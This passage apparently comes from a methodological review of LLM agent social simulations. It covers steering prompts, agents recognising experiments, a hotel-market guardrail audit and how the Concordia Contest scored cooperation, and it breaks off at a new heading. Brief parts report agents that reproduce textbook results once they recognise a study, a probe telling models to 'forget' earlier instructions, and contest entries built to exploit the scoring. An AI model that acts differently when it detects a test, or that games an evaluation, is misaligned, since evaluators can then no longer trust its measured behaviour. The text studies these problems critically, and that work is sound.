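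The paper reviews 42 studies published between 2023 and 2025. The reviewers could not access the frameworks of eight. The paper reports that 90.7% of the other 34 broke at least one principle, but only three met all six, which would put the share at 91.2%. Two of the paper's authors coded every principle as satisfied or violated, so a slight departure counts as much as one that ruins the study. The figure therefore shows how common departures are, not how many published findings are wrong.

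The clearest violation of minimal control is in a fake-news simulation by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024). They told their agents that humans often show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs, and that the agents should "demonstrate a similar tendency". Zhou and colleagues reran the simulation with 30 agents over 20 rounds. Two agents started with a false story, and in each round every agent talked to three others and decided what to believe. The share of agents who ended up believing the story was 56.11% with the original instruction and 32.78% without it. When the instruction was removed, agents often asked for independent verification before accepting a claim.

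The researchers then changed five words in each version of the prompt to check whether the difference between agents with and without the instruction was an accident of phrasing. The difference remained after every rewording. This supports their explanation, but it also means that the original effect was stable, so rewording the prompt alone would not have revealed that the confirmation bias came largely from an instruction to show it.

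Zhou and colleagues count an instruction as a violation if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect might disappear. "Talk to your neighbours" is not a violation, because nothing happens without it. The test is harder to apply to the telephone game, in which agents pass a message down a chain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked their agents to relay it "as accurately as possible". When Zhou and colleagues removed those words, the meaning drifted faster, and in several rounds the messages looked more like those of agents told to be inaccurate. Whether the original instruction was a mistake depends on what the study claimed to measure. It would spoil a study of how faithfully agents pass on rumours by default, but a study of the errors that remain when everyone tries to be accurate would need it.

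Personality descriptions raise a similar difficulty. The principles allow a role instruction to give an agent traits, and require agents to differ, but they forbid instructions about how to behave. A designer may therefore make an agent suspicious by nature but may not tell it to reject claims it can't check. In a study of trust, the two are nearly equivalent. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by counting it as a violation if a designer skews the set of agents towards the expected result, for instance by making most of them aggressive in a study of the general population.

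Five language models also checked the prompts of the 34 studies for steering instructions and flagged 65.3% of them. This figure is probably too high, since the models often flagged personality traits that human experts considered acceptable. A researcher can avoid arguing about whether a line counts as steering by removing it, running the study again and reporting how much the score changes.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

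Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so an agent in a copy of a famous experiment may recognise the experiment and produce the textbook result. Human participants sometimes do something similar when they work out what an experimenter hopes to see and behave accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that reveal an experiment's purpose demand characteristics.

To test whether models recognized the experiments, Zhou and colleagues showed each study's prompt to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3. They then told each model to forget its earlier instructions and name the phenomenon under study. Human annotators counted an answer as correct only if it named the phenomenon and described how it works. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of the 170 combinations of model and study. GPT-4o and Qwen3 reached 52.9%, and Llama 4 Scout about 38%.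 Zhou and colleagues counted a study as breaking the principle of unawareness if at least three of the five models identified it.

These figures measure what a model can infer when asked. The question mentions a possible replication of a social experiment, so it may prompt recognition that would not have occurred to an agent during a negotiation. An agent could also recognise an experiment without changing its behaviour. Researchers would need a different kind of test to find out which features of a prompt mark it as an experiment and whether those features affect the agent's decision.

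The rerun of a study by Cisneros-Velarde (2024) gives better evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. The study concerned Fritz Heider's balance theory. In the version it used, a group of three is balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. The original agents received a list of who liked whom and updated their own relationships. In the rerun, each agent had a personality and inferred the others' relationships from five rounds of group conversation. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

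Zhou and colleagues introduced the changes step by step to see which mattered. New rules of interaction alone made almost no difference. Distinct profiles lowered the share of balanced groups by 14%, and hiding the theory lowered it by 26%. When the theory was easy to see, agents often cited Heider by name in their reasoning to justify their actions. These citations are more direct evidence that the agents recognized the theory than a correct answer to a question asked afterwards.

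But hiding the theory also meant hiding the relationships. An agent that doesn't know two others are enemies can't easily take sides between them, even if it has a strong tendency to do so, and neither could a person. The drop could therefore reflect missing information as well as a failure to recognize the theory. A cleaner comparison would keep the list of relationships and disguise the experiment differently, perhaps as a dispute over stalls in the apple market.

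The paper's conclusion that balance "largely vanishes" may also be too strong. Each of the three agents has an attitude to each of the other two, which makes six relationships and 64 possible patterns. If balance requires the two members of each pair to agree, only five of these patterns are balanced. The simulation used all 64 equally often as starting points, so about 8% of the groups would have begun in balance. The final share of 34.4% is much lower than the original result but well above that starting level.

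### Agents without differences, contact or memory

The remaining principles rule out simulations whose named agents form little that a sociologist would call a group. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) simulated a growing social network whose agents differed only in their names and numbers of friends. Each newcomer saw how many friends everyone had and chose whom to befriend. Because language models choose some names more often than others, the researchers had to shuffle the names to keep this bias from distorting the network.

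In their rerun with 300 agents, Zhou and colleagues gave each agent a personality and hid how many friends each agent had. Newcomers talked to every existing member for five turns, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and chose up to three friends. The phenomenon under study still appeared, with a few agents gathering many friends while most had few. The distribution fitted a power law better than before, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 instead of 0.56, and was closer to the distribution researchers have found on Twitter. But the method requires many conversations, 44,850 for 300 agents if every newcomer talks to everyone already there.

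Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied herd behaviour with a prompt that told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer to a question. These others did not exist, so the design broke the principle of interaction. Zhou and colleagues replaced the count with a five-round discussion in which the other speakers had instructions to favour a particular answer, like the actors psychologists plant in conformity experiments. The agent then abandoned its own answer much less often, and in some configurations the effect vanished. But a discussion may also be weaker evidence than a count. Hearing that ten people chose B is a clear reason to reconsider, but someone who hears a few of them argue for B may notice that their arguments are poor.

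The agents in the telephone-game studies, for example, lacked memory. They rephrased each message as it arrived and had no earlier beliefs that could influence how they did so. A person who passes on a rumour about a neighbour, by contrast, usually knows something about the neighbour already.

All these reruns changed the result. Belief in fake news, balance and conformity fell, distortion in the telephone game grew, and the social network became more like a human one. Most of the reruns changed several things at once and used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3. The reruns show that the original findings depended on the set-up, but they don't establish that the new set-ups measure the constructs correctly.

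Some later studies apply the principles to their own designs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates AI developers, funders and regulators, leaves regulators' interventions out of the developers' prompts, so developer agents learn about an intervention only through its effects. The simulation also stores the true state of the world where the code that writes prompts can't access it. This design reduces the risk that a treatment changes agents' behavior merely because a prompt mentions it.

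### An audit of a hotel market

A hotel simulation by Zhu and Chang (2026) combines a doubtful role with a doubtful treatment. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, they audited this simulation, in which the same language model plays both seller and buyer. The seller questions the buyer for two rounds and then offers a hotel stay, which can include features such as breakfast, a view or late checkout. Each buyer has a hidden profile that contains a value for every feature, a spending limit and an alternative to the deal.

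The study tests whether two guardrails, rules that the platform imposes on sellers, make the market work better. An information rule blocks questions about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. A conduct rule prevents the seller from forcing extras into the basic package, so the buyer can decline them.

The main outcome is welfare, the total gain from a deal. Suppose a buyer pays price $p$ for a package $S$. Let $V(S)$ be the package's value to the buyer, $C(S)$ its cost to the seller, and $o$ the value of the buyer's alternative. Then

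$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{buyer surplus} &= V(S) - p - o\\
\text{seller profit} &= p - C(S)\\
\text{welfare} &= V(S) - C(S) - o
\end{aligned}
$$

Welfare is the buyer's surplus plus the seller's profit, so the price cancels out. A lower price moves money from the seller to the buyer without increasing welfare. Welfare rises only if more of the worthwhile deals go through or if the packages suit the buyers better. Surplus, profit and welfare are all zero when there is no deal.

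The first version of the study found that the two guardrails together raised average welfare at all three model sizes. But the conditions also differed in how sales worked. Sellers without guardrails had to offer a single package, which the buyer could accept or reject. Sellers with guardrails offered a basic package and optional extras, and a choice rule in the code picked the best combination for the buyer.

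In an invented example, a room is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60, while late checkout is worth 10 and costs 25. The buyer's alternative is worth nothing. If the seller has to name one package and offers both for 115, the buyer refuses because they are worth only 110 to her, and welfare is zero. If the seller can list extras separately and offers the room for 95 and late checkout for another 30, the buyer takes only the room, and welfare is 40. The gain comes from the offer form, which the seller didn't need a rule to use.

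Zhu and Chang repeated the comparison using the same offer format and choice rule for everyone and the same 30 buyer profiles at each size. The table shows the average change in welfare with both guardrails in force.

| Size of the Qwen2.5 model | Formats differ | Same format and choice rule | 95% interval for the controlled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
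| 3 billion parameters | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

If the effects of the guardrails and the format add up, the format accounts for about 80 of the 87 points in the smallest model, more than the entire gain in the middle one, and only 5 of the 29 points in the largest. Small models may be worse at putting together a single package the buyer will accept, and so benefit more from a format that lets the buyer choose. The study didn't test this explanation.

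In the controlled results, the direction of the guardrails' effect on welfare differs by model size, so the results don't show that guardrails reduce welfare in general. In the largest model, each guardrail alone lowered welfare slightly, by 3.5 and 8.4, but the two together raised it by 23.8. Most of that gain came from a rise in the share of deals completed, from 77% to 90%. Nothing comparable happened in the two smaller models, so Zhu and Chang don't treat the gain as evidence that the guardrails reinforce each other.

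### How much a result changes between runs

In the controlled study, each buyer profile went through each condition only once. Zhu and Chang picked the four profiles for which the guardrails had appeared to help most in the largest model and ran each condition three more times. The original effects averaged 229 (251, 191, 270 and 204). In the new runs, they averaged 37.6 (83.7, −68.3, 0 and 135), with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3.

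A fall of this kind is predictable. Write the observed effect for profile $i$ as

$$d_i = \delta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the effect that the guardrails have on average for that buyer and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise of the particular runs. Across all profiles the noise averages to zero. Among profiles that a researcher selects because $d_i$ is large, it averages to more than zero, since good luck helped to put them at the top. New runs bring new luck, and the effects shrink. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zhu and Chang selected the profiles on purpose to show it, and they don't present 37.6 as an estimate for all buyers.

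In these repeated runs, 49.9% of the variation came from differences between runs with the same profile and condition, while 4.9% came from the condition itself. A single dialogue was therefore not a stable measurement, even at a sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's output fairly predictable. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives one reason why runs can differ even at temperature zero. The computer's arithmetic has limited precision, so the output can depend on which other prompts are processed in the same batch. Exact repetition requires processing one prompt at a time.

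Researchers also have to analyse repeated runs correctly. With $n$ buyer profiles and $k$ runs of each in every condition, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the true effects across buyers and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in a comparison between two single runs. More runs reduce the noise but leave the differences between buyers untouched. An analysis that treats all $nk$ rows as separate buyers divides both parts by $k$ and reports too narrow an interval. Zhu and Chang avoid this by averaging the runs for each profile first.

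The formula also shows when a single run is enough. A researcher who wants to know whether guardrails help a particular buyer needs to repeat the dialogue. One run per buyer is less of a problem for estimating the average over 30 buyers, because the scatter across buyers, and so the interval, already includes the noise between runs. The negative result for the middle-sized model is therefore somewhat firmer than Zhu and Chang suggest, at least for that population of buyers.

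With only four profiles and this much scatter, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 181 or more. Zhu and Chang also tested how often an average as large as the observed one would appear if the sign of each profile's effect were random, and found that it would appear half the time. With four profiles, this test cannot give a two-sided probability below 0.125, so it could not have produced a conventionally significant result whatever effect the guardrails had.

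Large simulations are often too expensive to repeat. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares simulated trends with official statistics over several years. It openly reports only one run for each of these cases because replication would exceed a typical research budget, though it repeats its smaller experiments. Readers can therefore treat the figures with suitable caution, but they can't tell how much a second run would have differed.

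### Does the seller want profit?

Testing a guardrail against exploitation requires a seller that would exploit buyers without it. The hotel prompts described the seller as self-interested, and Zhu and Chang checked whether this description had the expected effect, which psychologists call a manipulation check. They compared three instructions: one that emphasised compliance, the standard one, and one that pressed the seller harder for profit. If the role worked as its name implies, profit should have risen from the first instruction to the third.

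Average profit was 25.8 with the compliant instruction, 57.5 with the standard one and 33.8 under pressure. The pressured sellers earned less than those given the standard instruction, even though they asked more questions that could help them extract money (0.83 per dialogue compared with 0.17).

This might mean that the instruction changed the seller's manner without giving it anything like a goal. But a seller can also aim for profit and be bad at getting it, and realised profit can't separate the aim from the skill. A better check might record the prices sellers ask for, or how they change an offer after learning that the buyer is in a hurry. The test was also very small, with only three buyer profiles and two runs of each per instruction. Zhu and Chang therefore leave open whether their seller has the incentive they gave it.

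They then replaced the language-model seller with two short programs whose aims they knew. These served as positive controls, cases in which the researcher knows what is present and can check that the measure responds to it. One program went through all possible offers and chose the most profitable. Without guardrails, it always picked the package that produced the most welfare, because a larger total gain allowed a larger profit, and it charged so much that the buyer kept none of the gain. Both guardrails together raised buyers' gains by 44.0 and lowered the seller's profit by 68.5, so welfare fell by 24.5.

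The other program's package included up to two forced extras that were worth less to the buyer than they cost to provide. Against this seller, the guardrails again gave buyers 44.0 more, but the seller lost only 25.3, so welfare rose by 18.7. The welfare measure could therefore detect a useful guardrail when the market contained the problem it was meant to solve. If the study had reported only the buyers' gains, the guardrails would have looked equally good in both markets.

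So a seller's self-interest alone doesn't make these guardrails valuable. They raise welfare if the seller wastes money on unwanted extras, and can lower it if the seller is greedy but efficient. Zhu and Chang don't know which program their language models resemble more closely, if either.

### Four checks and two ways to withhold a conclusion

Based on this experience, Zhu and Chang proposed four checks that a market simulation should pass before anyone attributes its effects to a policy.

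| Check | What it requires | Verdict on the hotel study |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive validity | The seller responds to its stated aim in the predicted direction | Inconclusive |
| Protocol isolation | The conditions differ only in the rule under test | Original version invalid; controlled version passes |
| Stochastic stability | The effect is clearly larger than the noise between runs | Inconclusive |
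| Complete accounting | The study reports completed deals, buyer surplus, seller profit and welfare together | Pass |

"Invalid" means that a known design flaw rules out the claimed interpretation. The original result is invalid because the offer format changed along with the guardrails, and more data would only have measured the combined effect of both changes more precisely. "Inconclusive" means that the question makes sense but the study hasn't gathered enough evidence to answer it. Neither verdict means that the guardrails have no effect. A study must pass all four checks, since a large sample can't make up for a confounded treatment.

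When a policy can't work without a new format, Zhu and Chang advise researchers to describe the format as part of the treatment. The original hotel result could then be presented as a finding about the guardrails and the offer form together, but not about the guardrails alone. Zhu and Chang also recommend keeping prompts and full transcripts, because outcome totals don't show how a seller arrived at its price.

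The audit is a small study. All its language models come from the Qwen2.5 family, which dates from 2024, and the largest is far smaller than today's leading systems. A buyer and seller that run on the same model may be easier on each other than agents that run on different models. The profiles are artificial, and in 43 of the 60 the buyer's alternative had negative value, so almost any tolerable offer was worth accepting. Two rounds of questions may give a seller little chance to exploit what it learns. Both authors work at Blossom AI, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit independently. Its figures are therefore weak evidence about other agent markets. The flaw in the original comparison doesn't depend on the sample, however, and researchers can check their own studies for it by reading the code.

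### The call for robustness audits

The hotel audit followed a broader proposal from May, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, in which Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should claim no more than their robustness checks support. In a robustness audit, researchers change features of the simulation one at a time and record whether the conclusion still holds.

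Much of their evidence comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where they wrote the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, as prose, as a list or as a table. In their later study, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the list, a 75-point shift. A paper that used only one version could have reported that strategic agents almost always cooperate, or that they rarely do. The May paper puts the largest shift at about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a check on DeepSeek alone would have missed the problem.

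Their proposal separates changes in how the prompt presents a situation from changes in the situation itself. If cooperation depends on whether the persona is written as a list or as prose, the finding is "implementation-sensitive", because the persona's format is not part of any theory of cooperation. If the result depends on a condition that matters in real life, it is "scope-limited". In their simulated social network, agents interacted mostly with agents who shared their opinion when the starting network connected like-minded agents to a moderate degree, but not when it connected fewer of them. This usefully limits the claim about echo chambers to certain networks. The other possible verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

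The two papers are also an unplanned example of how unstable such findings can be. In the May paper, doubling the number of posts in the feed from five to ten significantly increased the tendency of GPT-5.2 agents to interact with their own side, while the probability of activation had no significant effect. In the later study, the probability of activation had a significant effect and the number of posts did not. The later study used a more sensitive comparison, which could explain why it detected a small effect of activation. But the estimated effect of the number of posts also fell, from 0.030 to 0.001. A single audit, even with 30 runs per condition, may not be enough to establish which features matter.

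Ye and colleagues answer the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to its set-up by noting that other fields have routines for dealing with this, such as running an analysis under many reasonable choices. A more serious objection is the number of simulations required. Their taxonomy has thirteen dimensions. Testing one alternative on each, with 30 runs on each of four models, would take 1,680 simulations including the baseline. Testing every combination of two options per dimension would require 8,192 configurations for each model. Testing one alternative at a time misses effects that appear only in combination, such as the one the two hotel guardrails seemed to have in the largest model. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the features most likely to affect the particular claim and stating which remain untested. Even a large audit misses an error that every tested version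 shares, such as an instruction to show confirmation bias.

### How much an exploratory simulation needs

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, think simulations serve social science mainly by revealing patterns and suggesting hypotheses. The amount of validation should therefore depend on the question, which is a reason to ask less of many studies. Their example is Thomas Schelling's work on segregation, which used a few simple rules to show how divided neighbourhoods can arise. It did not reproduce a particular city, and a detailed copy of one would have explained less. They also cite a language-model version in which segregation appeared although the agents were fairly alike. The variety of profiles that the PIMMUR principles require seems unnecessary for studying how segregation can arise.

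The critics largely agree that the evidence a study needs depends on its claims and purpose. Zhou and colleagues accept that researchers may simplify memory or interaction to isolate a mechanism, and apply their principles only when a study makes claims about human groups. Ye and colleagues ask for modest evidence from exploratory work, more from studies that explain why something happens, and most from those that recommend policies. Even an exploratory study should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.

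The comparison with Schelling is weak, though, because his rules are short enough for a reader to follow from the assumptions to the result. A language-model agent's role instruction may be just as short, but the rule that produces the agent's choices is somewhere inside the model, and the instruction may describe it badly. A surprising pattern could then lead researchers to a hypothesis about neighbours when the format of the persona caused it.

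Exploratory studies can reasonably omit human data, large samples and most of the thirteen dimensions, but omitting a comparison in which only the treatment changes is harder to justify. For the hotel result, that comparison took only 360 simulated dialogues. Without it, the first result would have been an attractive hypothesis, and someone might have spent a lot of money testing it on real travellers.

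## How the Concordia Contest scored cooperation

The hotel study could calculate welfare because its code stored what every room and extra was worth to each buyer. Researchers studying cooperation usually have no such record and have to decide what to count. The Concordia Contest is probably the most elaborate attempt to do this in an environment with a game master. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, organised it with Google DeepMind and three universities for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Entrants programmed agents, and the organisers tested them in social situations that the entrants had not seen.

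### Two definitions of cooperative intelligence

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals while also raising social welfare, in many kinds of situation and with many kinds of partner. The organisers published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. That paper starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then adds a wide range of co-players and counts only goals that bring mutual gains. The new definition no longer mentions social welfare, and this omission matters for the scoring.

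The organisers built each scenario from two parts, a division they took from Melting Pot, an earlier set of tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The substrate is the situation and its rules. The background population consists of the other players, whose strategies the organisers modelled on familiar human types, such as the naive altruist, the stubborn negotiator and the person who cooperates as long as others do. A scenario is then

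$$G = \langle E, \rho, m \rangle$$

where $E$ is the substrate, $\rho$ the background strategy and $m$ the mode, which determines how many players run the submitted agent.

In resident mode, the submitted agent plays most of the roles. If the apple market has four merchants, three might run the entrant's code and one the organisers'. This tests whether the three keep cooperating when they are joined by a stranger who may not cooperate. In visitor mode, only one merchant runs the entrant's code, and it has to work out the customs of a market that the other three dominate. An agent that cooperates only with copies of itself should do well as a resident and badly as a visitor.

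Entrants submitted only a harness. The organisers ran every harness on the same language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and capped the number of calls an agent could make per step. Richer teams therefore could not buy an advantage, and differences between entries reflect the harnesses. Each agent also received a life history, with memories and personality traits, that entrants could not see in advance.

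There were five substrates. Before the competition, the organisers tagged each one with the abilities they expected it to demand.

| Setting | What the agents do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over fruit for several rounds | negotiation, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
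| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike or earn their wages | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| State Formation | Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers on side | negotiation, persuasion |

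### From a sale to a score between 0 and 1

The contest scored agents by their individual returns, whereas the general protocol would score an agent by the share of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. The organisers justify using individual returns by their choice of scenarios, which they call "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that an agent does well in them if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain.

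At the apple stall, a reward model, itself based on a language model, turns the game master's account of the outcome into a number $x$. The organisers then rescaled it:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario.

In an example with invented figures, Maeve Parsnipvale meets three customers. A basket of apples costs her two coins and is worth six to each customer, and the rules allow any price from one coin to six. She can therefore earn at most 12 coins and lose at most 3. If she sells a basket to each customer for four coins, she earns 6 coins in total and scores (6 + 3)/(12 + 3) = 0.60. The table compares this with other ways of running the stall.

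| What Maeve does | Her profit | Gain to both sides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to all three customers at four coins | 6 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Sells to two at five coins and loses the third | 6 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Sells to all three at cost | 0 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Refuses every sale | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The organisers may have wanted the score for selling at cost, since they were looking for mutual gains and told entrants to minimise irrational losses. But they also asked for social welfare in the call for entries, and by that measure a merchant who sells at cost does far more good than one who sells nothing. The score in the second row is harder to defend under either definition, because Maeve drove away a customer when both of them could have gained. This problem is probably smaller in the strike and the pub, where an agent's return depends more on what the group achieves. Reporting the joint gain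 beside the individual return, as in the hotel audit, would show how much of a score comes from taking a larger share.

The organisers also put uncooperative populations into some evaluation scenarios to see whether agents would adapt. A high return in those scenarios shows that an agent can protect itself, so averaging it with returns from the other scenarios mixes self-protection with cooperation.

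### What the entries achieved

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents for the final evaluation. The average score over 14 held-out scenarios was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. The meaning of that score depends on where the theoretical extremes lie. In the invented market, a merchant who splits every gain equally scores 0.60 and one who does nothing scores 0.20, so an average of 0.426 doesn't mean that the agents cooperated 43% of the time. Scores also varied a lot between scenarios, and in one the average approached 0.90.

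The standard error is small because the agents played many runs. It would be larger if it reflected the choice of scenarios. For example, if the averages of the 14 scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.20 (an invented figure), treating the scenarios as a sample of cooperative situations would give a standard error of $0.20/\sqrt{14}$, or about 0.053.

The organisers compared the entries with a baseline they called the rational agent. Five entries scored significantly higher, and most of the rest were indistinguishable from it or worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a post about the results, reports that 15 submissions beat the best baseline. The two figures are compatible because most of those 15 led the rational agent by too little to rule out chance. The ranking used Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of pairwise comparisons into a single number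 for each agent. The best entry had a rating of 1588 and the rational agent 1477. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the best entry should win about 65% of comparisons with the rational agent.

The top five entries and the rational agent then played one another. In2ai_megamind, which had led the first round, came last by Elo and fourth under three other ranking methods. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had been fourth in the first round. Six agents are too few for firm conclusions, but the change in rankings suggests that success with one set of partners may not carry over to another. This supports the organisers' decision to vary the partners, but it also makes a single number for cooperative intelligence harder to interpret.

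All of these results come from a small model released in 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the contest with a newer model, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current agents cooperate. For its results to be comparable, a rerun would need to use version 1.8.9 of Concordia, as the contest did. *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*, by Vezhnevets and Leibo, describes a later version that expands the original framework.

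### The argument from the tags

If the scenarios test the abilities named in their tags, agents should score lower where a tag is present, because there is one more thing they can fail at. The organisers tested this with a regression. In simplified form,

$$y_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu_{ij}\phi,\ (1-\mu_{ij})\phi\big), \qquad \log\frac{\mu_{ij}}{1-\mu_{ij}} = \alpha + \sum_k (\beta_k + b_{ik})\,t_{jk}$$

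Here $y_{ij}$ is the score of agent $i$ in scenario $j$, $\mu_{ij}$ is its expected value and $\phi$ controls the scatter. The beta distribution suits scores that lie between 0 and 1. The indicator $t_{jk}$ is 1 if scenario $j$ carries tag $k$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the average effect of the tag, and $b_{ik}$ is how far the effect on agent $i$ departs from that average. A coefficient of −0.6, for example, would lower an expected score of 0.50 to 0.35.

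Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* says that a benchmark that successfully probes cooperation should show this pattern.

Because the organisers chose the tags in advance, they could not label a scenario "persuasion" after watching agents fail in it. But the tagged scenarios may have been harder for other reasons. In State Formation, an agent must deal with both a rival elder and its own villagers, and a small model may lose track of them. The organisers acknowledge that the model sometimes produced no relevant output, and entrants complained of agents that said one thing and did another. The rescaling could also contribute, because if the theoretical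 maximum requires every player to make the right choice, even a competent agent will score well below 1.

The distribution of the tags makes these explanations hard to separate. Reality Show has all the tags of Labor Collective Action plus convention following. If every scenario carries the tags of its setting, the estimated effect of convention following is the difference between those two settings, which also differ in their games, characters and payoffs. Coordination, hidden information and social networks occur only in Pub Coordination, so the data can't separate their effects. No regression can recover eight separate effects from five setting averages. A Bayesian model will still produce eight estimates, but its prior assumptions will partly determine them. Tags that varied between scenarios within a setting would help, although 14 scenarios would still be few.

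### Inferring abilities from demands

The organisers also estimated a profile of abilities for each agent. They used measurement layouts, a method that Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* to work out why a system fails. A measurement layout is a network of assumptions about which abilities a task requires and how they combine. It uses the demands of many tasks and a system's results on them to estimate the ability levels that would best explain those results. This works for a single system, whereas factor analysis needs a population of systems to compare.

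Burden and colleagues tried the method on 68 agents that had to find a reward in a three-dimensional arena. Leaving out noise and the direction of the reward, their model was roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\text{navigation} - \text{distance}) \times \sigma(\text{vision} - \text{smallness})$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two parts are multiplied because good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. An agent that reaches large, distant rewards but misses small ones nearby must have poor vision. The inference works because the tasks vary distance and size separately. Burden and colleagues state this as a condition of the method: the tasks must jointly control for alternative explanations.

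The contest's scenarios meet this condition much less well, because a tag is only present or absent, whereas distance in the arena is a quantity. Every setting except Haggling has the persuasion tag, so an agent may appear persuasive because it did comparatively well outside Haggling. According to the profiles, the best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Both findings are plausible, but they may reflect other differences between the settings with a tag and those without it.

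The profiles also can't provide a second confirmation that the tags are right, because the organisers kept only the tags that correlated negatively with the score. This selection makes sense for a model in which demands must make a task harder, but it removes the tags that didn't fit that prediction.

The organisers tested whether the profiles could predict scores that had not been used to estimate the profiles. The measurement layouts predicted about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Most predictions were more accurate than guessing each agent's average, but for some agents every method did worse than that. Since the predictors also included the setting and the mode, the tags may have contributed little to the successful predictions. Fitting the models with and without the tags would show how much the tags add.

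### Separating persuasion from difficulty

Discriminant evidence would require scenarios that differ in little besides the ability under test. Suppose agents average 0.55 in Haggling and 0.40 in State Formation. A researcher could rewrite State Formation so that the other village's elder already wants the alliance, while keeping the characters, text length and payoffs the same. If the average rises to 0.54, the need for persuasion probably held agents back in the original version, but if it only reaches 0.41, something else did.

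Changing the agents would strengthen the test. Removing the part of a harness that plans arguments should lower scores in the original version but make little difference in the rewritten one, whereas removing a part that only helps the model follow instructions should lower scores in both. Researchers could also ask each agent, outside the game, which action brings the highest reward if the others agree. They could then add the rate of wrong answers to the regression to see whether the effect of persuasion remains.

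The entrants' descriptions suggest that caution may be another confound. Three of the six highest-rated entries in the first round relied on avoiding risk. One, which finished third overall, gave every action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest expected loss. Caution can be part of cooperating well with strangers, some of whom will exploit a trusting partner, but an agent could also avoid losses without recognising any opportunity for mutual gain. The Stag Hunt, one of the games in Reality Show, could help to separate caution from cooperation, because both players earn most when each takes the risk of relying on the other. An agent that scores well only where caution is rewarded would do badly in that game.

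### Learning the test

During the development phase, teams could submit an agent every 24 hours and see its rank on a public leaderboard. Several teams later reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. The organisers suspect overfitting, meaning that teams had adapted their agents to particular scenarios. If so, some of the development scores measured familiarity with the test.

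The evaluation may also have been harder. It introduced uncooperative populations, and entrants reported that a change of evaluation model during the contest had disrupted their comparisons. The rational agent's scores could help separate overfitting from increased difficulty, provided nobody had tuned the agent to the development scenarios. For example, if an entry's score fell from 0.60 to 0.45 while the rational agent's fell from 0.50 to 0.42, harder scenarios would account for 0.08 of the entry's drop, and the remaining 0.07 might be due to overfitting.

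The organisers produced the held-out scenarios by changing the time, place and number of players in the same five substrates, so even these scenarios were not very new. An agent that did well in them had shown that it could handle another fruit market or another pair of villages, but had not been tested on an unfamiliar kind of social problem.

The organisers had announced the scoring procedure, and some entrants designed their agents around it. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, which is useful in resident mode, where most of the players are copies. Sherlock switched strategies depending on whether it classified itself as a resident or a visitor. They finished 20th and 23rd by Elo in the first round, so neither seems to have gained much. A better version of this approach could raise an agent's score without making it better at cooperating with strangers.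 Publishing separate results for the two modes would make this easier to notice.

### Traits rated by a language model

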